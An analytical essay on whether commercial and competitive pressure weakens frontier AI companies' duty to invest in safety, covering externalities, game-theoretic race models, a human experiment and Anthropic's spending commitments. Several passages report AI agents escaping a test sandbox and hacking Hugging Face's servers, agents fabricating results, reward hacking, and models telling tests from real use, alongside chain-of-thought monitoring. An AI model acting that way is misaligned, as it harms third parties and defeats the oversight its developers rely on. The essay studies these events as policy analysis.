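# AI companies' moral duty to build safely, and the pressure of money and power against it

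## What safety costs an AI company, and who bears the risk if it is neglected

A small group of companies, known as frontier AI companies, trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders say that the technology could do catastrophic harm, but they also compete for customers, investors, staff and political favour, and that competition rewards speed. The moral question is what such a company owes to the people it puts at risk, and whether the pressure of money and power weakens that duty. An answer has to start from what safety costs the company and who bears the risk when it spends too little.

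The companies sell access to general-purpose models, which write text and software, answer questions and make images. More and more of the models also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with limited human direction. Consumers use the models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and businesses pay to use the same models in their own work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

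One kind of harm is misuse, where a person uses a model to do damage. Bengio and colleagues find well-documented cases of scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common they are. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

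Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to stop it. Preventing this is part of alignment, the work of making a system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and some made up results.

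Users also bear risk in everyday use. At least eight US states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

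### What safety investment consists of

A company invests in safety when it spends money, staff time and computing power, or accepts delays and lost sales, to reduce the harm its systems may do. Besides paying wages for safety work, it gives up other work that the same staff could often have done. An engineer who spends a month looking for holes in a test environment, for example, does not spend that month on the next model. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the response had taken substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure.

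Safety checks also use computing power that could otherwise train models or serve paying customers. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, an automated system reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and says it is putting significantly more computing power into it.

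Testing takes time, and a company earns nothing from a finished model until it is released. The tests, which the industry calls evaluations, are also getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A company therefore has to do more work to be as confident in its results as it was last year. Checking old results also takes work. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs to establish that Claude had hacked three outside organisations.

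A company that delays loses the sales it would have made in the meantime, and perhaps the customers who sign with a rival and stay there. The size of the loss depends on what competitors do, which theorists have modelled as a race, and on what the company has promised its investors. Shortly after its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer and halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Outsiders can hardly estimate what such delays cost, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have been ready.

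The least visible cost of safety is the business a company loses by refusing customers. OpenAI runs filters on its commercial products to stop models from pursuing high-risk hacking, and such filters will probably turn away some honest security professionals along with the criminals. The company loses some or all of that business to competitors with less restrictive models.

Some of this spending pays for itself. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Even a company with no conscience would therefore spend something on safety to keep its customers and reputation. The moral difficulty begins with safety measures that would protect other people without benefiting the company.

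### Why the company's sums leave strangers out

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. In an example with invented figures, a company can release a model now or spend six more weeks testing it. Releasing early would earn an extra $100 million but add a 1% chance of an accident, such as a wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks, that does $20 billion of damage. If the accident happened, the company would pay $1 billion of that in compensation. Its expected loss is therefore 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which leaves it an expected gain of $90 million from releasing early. The expected loss to everyone is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. That is twice what the company earns by releasing early, and people with no connection to the company bear most of the $190 million it does not cover.

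The same reasoning applies generally. Let *B* be the company's gain from releasing early, *p* the added probability of an accident, *D* the damage, and *s* the share of the damage that the company would pay for. A company that counts only its own gains and losses releases early whenever *B* is greater than *s* × *p* × *D*. If everyone's losses count, and *B* is the only benefit, early release is worthwhile only when *B* is greater than *p* × *D*. When *B* lies between those two amounts, early release profits the company, but the expected damage exceeds the gain. In the example, this range runs from $10 million to $200 million. It shrinks to nothing as *s* approaches 1, where the company would pay for all the damage.

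Customers gain from having a better model sooner, and strangers may too if the model speeds up the search for a drug, so some delays do more harm than good. In the worst case that people fear, an AI system kills everyone, including the company's own staff and shareholders. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but their share of the loss is a tiny fraction of the whole, and a company that weighs only its own share will still run risks that the rest of humanity would refuse.

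Customers, insurers, courts and governments could push a company towards the right amount of safety if they knew roughly what *p* and *D* were, but mostly they do not. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The lack of evidence is a second failure, because even a buyer or regulator who cares about strangers has trouble telling a careful company from a careless one.

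Voluntary measures narrow this gap only slightly. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. They write that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Readers can therefore see what a company has promised but have little to measure the results against.

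### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products and relied on a sealed environment to contain them. The agents got out onto the internet and, looking for ways to pass the test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages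 and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

The damage was modest for an incident of this kind, but it fell on a company and users who had no part in the test. OpenAI runs the test to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so the test was itself a safety investment. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

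OpenAI gives both technical and organisational reasons for the breach. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and the agents kept working on tasks that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents also picked up goals from one another. The organisational reason was that OpenAI did not monitor these tests the way it already monitored much of its other work. The company says the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

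People had also seen signs of trouble. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to a message board the agents had improvised, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

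OpenAI's August account does not name commercial pressure as a cause. The outside investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research could not have determined whether it was one, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, not whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI set those terms, limited the investigation to one week of activity and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

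California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed commercial pressure when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In a statement carried in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made 27 of them public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that this count comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled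 on any of the allegations.

For now, the claim that haste caused the break-in depends on a litigant's word. The monitoring existed, extending it would have taken computing power and staff, and the tests were running again within two days. These facts fit the claim, but they fit simple misjudgement about as well.

### If the gravest risks are overstated

Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Both numbers are personal judgements, since there is no record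 of such catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A sceptic can fairly ask why patients should wait longer for new drugs because of a guess.

The July incident offers the sceptics some support. The agents were trying to get a test score. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. On this reading, the episode was a security failure with known remedies, far from an attempt by a machine to take over. But OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot", and hundreds of agents spent days attacking a real company without any human telling them to.

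Critics also distrust the people who issue the warnings. The Hindustan Times reports that some regard past predictions, such as Amodei's about job losses, as marketing stunts or a distraction from other problems. Some also suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their stock market listings for financial reasons and presented the delay as caution. These suspicions may be partly right. But sceptics have interests too (Hugging Face's business depends on the open sharing of models), and a motive on either side is a reason to check a claim more carefully.

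If Delangue is right, *D* is far smaller than people alarmed about AI believe. Most of the case for halting AI development then fails, as does much of the case for long, expensive delays, and six weeks of extra testing may sometimes cost more than they save. But the fraud, the break-ins and the alleged harm to teenagers using chatbots do not depend on any forecast of extinction, and a company can still leave others to bear the consequences. A company whose leaders privately shared Delangue's estimate while warning the public of catastrophe would also face questions about its honesty.

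## Why competing companies choose less safety than they would want

In the invented example of a company that could release a model now or test it for six more weeks, the gain from early release was a fixed sum. In a real market, the gain depends on what rivals do in those six weeks, and the rivals face the same choice. Competition can therefore push every company below even the level of safety it would choose if it considered only its own interests and ignored harm to strangers. Theorists study this problem with models of races, in which they represent each company by a few numbers and work out where its choices settle. They can use these models to find which circumstances give companies a reason to hurry, but not to establish how dangerous AI is, because the level of danger is one of their assumptions.

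### A race that only one company can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known of these models. Several companies compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could build the system without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A company's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if its system works, but if the system fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

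If the winner's system works, each company that lost the race gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a company does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that expects the winner to take all its customers has high enmity even if its staff like and admire the winner.

Suppose there are two companies, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *L* and chooses a safety level of *x*. To overtake it, the laggard has to cut its own safety level to just below *x* − *L*. Its system would then work with a probability of about *x* − *L*, so that is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability *x* and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*, which makes its expected payoff (1 − *e*) × *x*. Overtaking gains the laggard nothing as long as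 *x* − *L* is no greater than (1 − *e*) × *x*, which simplifies to *x* being no greater than *L* / *e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it goes exactly that far:

safety = lead / *e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as *e*.

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it made no cut. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The technology and the companies' skill are the same in both cases, so the risk rises only because losing is worse for the companies.

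In the first case, if both companies could agree on complete safety and keep their places in the race, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. Neither can achieve this alone, because the laggard could overtake a leader that raised its safety level. In the second case, high enmity makes the race more dangerous and also leaves the laggard with nothing whether the leader succeeds or fails, so the laggard has no reason to sign such an agreement.

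Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to test one way of lowering enmity. Companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, so the loser of the race would have less to envy. In their version, enmity shrinks by a factor of (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *g*), where *t* is the share of profits pledged and *g* is how bad companies think it is for the money to go to good causes, on the same scale as *e*. If companies pledged half and *g* were 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 would fall to about 0.28. A leader that is 0.2 ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4. The promise has to be believable, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that had won that much might also have the power to break it.

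### More rivals and more information

Real companies do not know in advance who will lead, so Armstrong and colleagues drew each company's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, then calculated the average chance of disaster. When the maximum is low, cutting precautions matters more to winning than skill does. The table applies their formulas to one such race, with a maximum of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5.

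| What each company knows | Chance of disaster, two companies | Chance of disaster, five companies |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 60% | 84% |
| Only its own capability | 82% | 89% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 87% |

Extra rivals usually make this race more dangerous, whatever the companies know about capability. When everyone's capability is public, this is because a leader with more rivals is more likely to have one close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when skill matters more than cutting corners and each company knows only its own capability. In that case only weak companies take risks, and the most capable company in a large group is seldom weak.

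In the model, the race is safest when no company knows where it stands, because each then sets its precautions for an average race. A company that learns a rival is right behind has to cut its precautions. This result depends on each company choosing its safety level only once, so that no company can use what it learns to reward a careful rival or retaliate against a reckless one. Real companies make such choices every few months, so the result may not be a good argument against openness between them.

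### When companies can hold back together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) looks for the conditions under which companies would be careful, expecting others to be careful too. All three authors were then affiliated with OpenAI. They define cooperation as each company keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level while still competing over everything else.

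"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. A company is more willing to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful, gains more when everyone is careful, and loses less when it is the only careful one. It is also more willing if it would gain less by being careless while the others are careful, and if it expects to suffer more when everyone is careless.

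An example with invented payoffs shows how these factors work together. Suppose a company gets 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 8 if it alone is careless and 4 if both are careless. Being careful is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If lost customers or fines cut the payoff from being the only careless company from 8 to 5, that likelihood only has to exceed four-ninths. If that payoff were 12, being careless would be the better choice in a single round however much the company trusted its rival. Askell and colleagues point out that repeated dealings help, because a company that exploits a careful rival can expect the rival to retaliate later.

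Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually keep cutting safety to get there before their competitors. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and customers' choices make drug makers bear more of the harm that a bad product does. These pressures set a minimum level of safety, and companies compete above it. Self-regulation may need government backing to work. Askell and colleagues write that in the US, the nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions.

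Even without a minimum safety standard, companies might hold back if they feared a disaster that would ruin them all. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that making such an agreement enforceable was very hard. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard.

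In one model, two companies develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each step raises the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company whose rival was not advancing would continue as long as further development raised its profits proportionally faster than the hazard threatened them. Once the hazard is high enough, each company prefers to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

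That result requires each company to learn quickly what the other is doing and to trust it. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-sustaining, and disaster is then certain. If each company thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because companies that would quickly learn of a rival's stop may each be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

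AI companies can also slow down and speed up again, as OpenAI did when it paused and resumed parts of its work in 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows for this in a model where two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate slower than that maximum. There is no risk while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. While it is above, both companies face the risk, even during a pause, because the dangerous systems still exist.

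The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by holding back capability gains so that safety work can keep up. At low hazard, they race. At middling hazard, either racing or pacing can last, and the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. At high hazard, pacing can last but constant racing cannot. Pacing can hold without a law or contract because a company that sped ahead would expose itself to the hazard and its rival would chase it. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress and more patient companies both favour pacing. They also find that restraint can come too late. In the pacing strategy they study, two equally advanced companies pause if they are slightly above the threshold but keep racing if they are far above it.

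The hazard needed to make pacing more profitable than racing depends on how fast profits grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that both companies' profits grow by 8% a year when they race and that the safety threshold rises at half their racing speed. Pacing would then reduce each company's profit growth by 4 percentage points a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both would earn more by racing forever than by pacing forever unless the hazard exceeded about 4% a year. A steady hazard of 4% a year adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Companies in the model accept such odds because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the losses to society.

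If Clément Delangue is right that the gravest risks are close to zero, the low-hazard case applies and racing is not a failure. A slowdown might even protect the leading companies from competition, as some critics fear government intervention would.

When the hazard is real, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can hide its internal systems before deploying them, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues, because knowing how close a rival is can make a company rush, while seeing a rival slow down gives it a reason to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden system creates no risk until the company deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it.

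### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A company may hurry because it prefers money sooner, because others bear part of the risk, or because it wants to beat its rivals to a prize. Gan (2026) tried to measure each of these in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain, and finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

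Delay lowers the risk in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much an extra month would have to reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before a company would accept it. He calls this amount the hurdle, and for a racing company it is

hurdle = *N* × *r* + *k* × (*N* − 1) × *q*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future money, *k* is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and *q* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies and Gan's figures, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that. Another 0.50 points come from the externality, because each company counts only a third of the hazard that it adds. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. If a common rule bound all three companies and served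 their joint interest, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, since no company could use speed to take the prize from another.

In Gan's model, companies that race put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Even this rule is designed only for the companies' benefit, because their objective in the model leaves out everyone else's losses.

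Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the 7.5 points depend heavily on how he built it. He assumed that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the 7.5 points are what discounting and the externality could not explain. The 75% risk is also an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month.

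The effect of removing the contest also depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the externality. In the 75% case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. In the 25% case, it closes 69% if removed first and 20% if removed second. If the risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes companies race as fast as he assumed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10%, though he argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. His conclusion that a prize for finishing first makes companies hurry more, and that the externality strengthens this effect, is more credible than his estimates of the effect's size.

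In the same model, companies hurry more as their number grows, and the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month for two companies to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors reached a related conclusion in another 2026 model, where splitting an industry among more companies moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Gan instead gives each added company its own computing power. If each company also brings its own fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

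If only one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research share from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If all three instead had to use 25% of their computing power for safety, up from 5%, they would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to that safety requirement would lower the risk to about 4%.

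Complete openness would also end the race in Gan's model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. In practice, companies publish late and omit details, and what they publish would also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

### An experiment with people

Modellers assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.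 The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen to be unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who was unsafe every time. The published payoffs still gave players a strong temptation to be unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safety would each earn 59 points. In the 90% group, two players who never chose safety would each expect about 7. But a player who made a single unsafe choice against an always-safe opponent would win the whole prize and expect about 99.

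Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate test of people's appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players behaved unsafely 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later.

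The results about rivalry came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. In one of them, a player whose opponent had just been unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of being unsafe next. The analysis they had registered beforehand allows for lasting differences between pairs, since some pairs may have been more reckless throughout. Its comparable estimate is much smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Copying could also increase safety, since players tended to be safer after their opponent made a safe move. Anthropic hopes for something similar among AI companies and calls it a race to the top.

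The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen safely, each step by which a player had fallen behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant without an adjustment for players' first moves (*p* = 0.113). In simpler versions, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to make an unsafe choice.

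The experiment shows that people will often take a large personal risk to win a race, but it does not establish that falling behind is the reason. Every group had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident can harm people who had no say in the decision. A few pounds are also a poor stand-in for a company's future.

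### How far the assumptions fit AI companies

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has a finish line and a single winner, but Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development has to work that way. Companies may instead keep competing to stay ahead, with none winning for good. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, which in some industries has been worth more than being first. Several companies now sell competing AI models, and customers can switch between them, so coming second is still valuable. This suggests an enmity well below 1. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

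Even if the race between AI companies has no end, it rewards speed, especially when the companies are close together. One company might also win outright if AI systems began to build more capable successors, which then did the same. Through this process, known as recursive self-improvement, a lead of a few months could grow until no one could catch up. Companies that expect this have reason to act as though there will be a single winner, even if they turn out to be wrong.

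The models also build in a conflict between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a company's score, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a pace companies don't affect. In practice, carelessness can also slow a company down, as when OpenAI's response to the July break-in delayed its research. Still, Askell and colleagues point out that competition can reduce safety work even when that work speeds up development, if the same money would speed it up more elsewhere.

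Safety may also help a company sell its products. Buyers who can judge how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it, and a company that expects to last has a reputation to protect. A bank that lets AI agents work in its accounts would probably pay extra for agents that stay within their instructions. In the race model, the effect can be large. Suppose higher sales made up for half the speed lost to safety, so that each unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit. The leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 would then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If higher sales made up for all the lost speed, competition would not push companies to cut safety, and the best policy might be to help buyers compare products.

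The market rewards only the kinds of safety that buyers can see and care about. Askell and colleagues expect customers to know little about how safe an AI system is, and waiting for accidents to show which systems are safer is a poor way to find out if one of those accidents could be catastrophic. The market will probably reward reliable agents that don't delete their owners' files, but it will do much less to protect strangers, such as the users of Hugging Face.

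The last assumption is that a disaster ruins every company equally. Bova and colleagues note that the disaster need not mean extinction, since a ban on the technology after a serious accident could have the same effect on the companies. But many accidents would leave them in business. If both companies kept a quarter of what a successful winner would have gained, even after a disaster, the same derivation would give the leader in the first case a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.4. The laggard has less to lose from a milder disaster, so it is more willing to cut its precautions to overtake, and the leader has to cut its own further to stay ahead.

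If instead only the company that caused the disaster were ruined, and its rival kept that quarter, the leader's safety level would rise to 0.6. The laggard would have more to lose by overtaking, so the leader could be more careful without losing its place. The July break-in falls between these cases, because OpenAI bore the cost of its own response and now faces California's lawsuit, but is still competing.

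## How investors, revenue targets and spending commitments raise the cost of delay

In the race models, a company hurries because a rival might reach the prize first. Real companies also have bills to pay, many of which they agreed to before they knew how well their next AI model would sell. Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, gives the clearest view of those bills. A prospectus describes a US company's finances and risks before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

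Anthropic commits years ahead to pay for computing power, and it earns the money by selling access to its models. Customers use the models more when a new one comes out, so if Anthropic postpones a release, it loses income while its bills stay the same. Investors who paid for fast growth may then decide the company is worth less.

### What Anthropic earns and what it has promised to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Its net loss for the same period was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so they gain value when the company does. Under accounting rules, Anthropic must record that gain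 as a loss, although it pays out no cash. Its operating loss, the cost of running the business minus revenue, was only $693 million, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

Anthropic's largest expense was computing power, at $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that about two-thirds of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic is therefore paying mainly for models it hopes to sell later.

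Anthropic has promised to pay far more in future. Reuters journalists saw a draft of its prospectus in September and reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six suppliers. The table breaks down this spending, using figures from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Planned spending | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
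| Google | $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares |

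Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, and Anthropic can hardly escape that part.

Later totals are higher because they include more contracts and cover a longer period. By late October the xAI deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A second draft also listed $86 billion for renting Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies. These two changes raise the total from $518 billion to about $640 billion, consistent with the "over $600 billion" that the Wall Street Journal reported from that draft. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays the Journal's report, adds that Anthropic was negotiating for perhaps $150 billion more. That would bring the total to about $790 billion.

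Anthropic blanked out the total of its computing commitments in the October filing. MarketWatch put it at up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that this estimate mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion through 2045 in an amended filing. The contracts listed above account for all but roughly $100 billion of that. Some of the difference may be spending in the later years, which the first estimate did not cover. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $70 billion of the total falls due within 12 months and about $450 billion by 2030.

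### Why revenue has to keep growing

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much it will sell. Its customers commit to much less, and many pay for what they use and can use less the next month. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns that growing more slowly than it expects could strain its cash and increase the risk of default.

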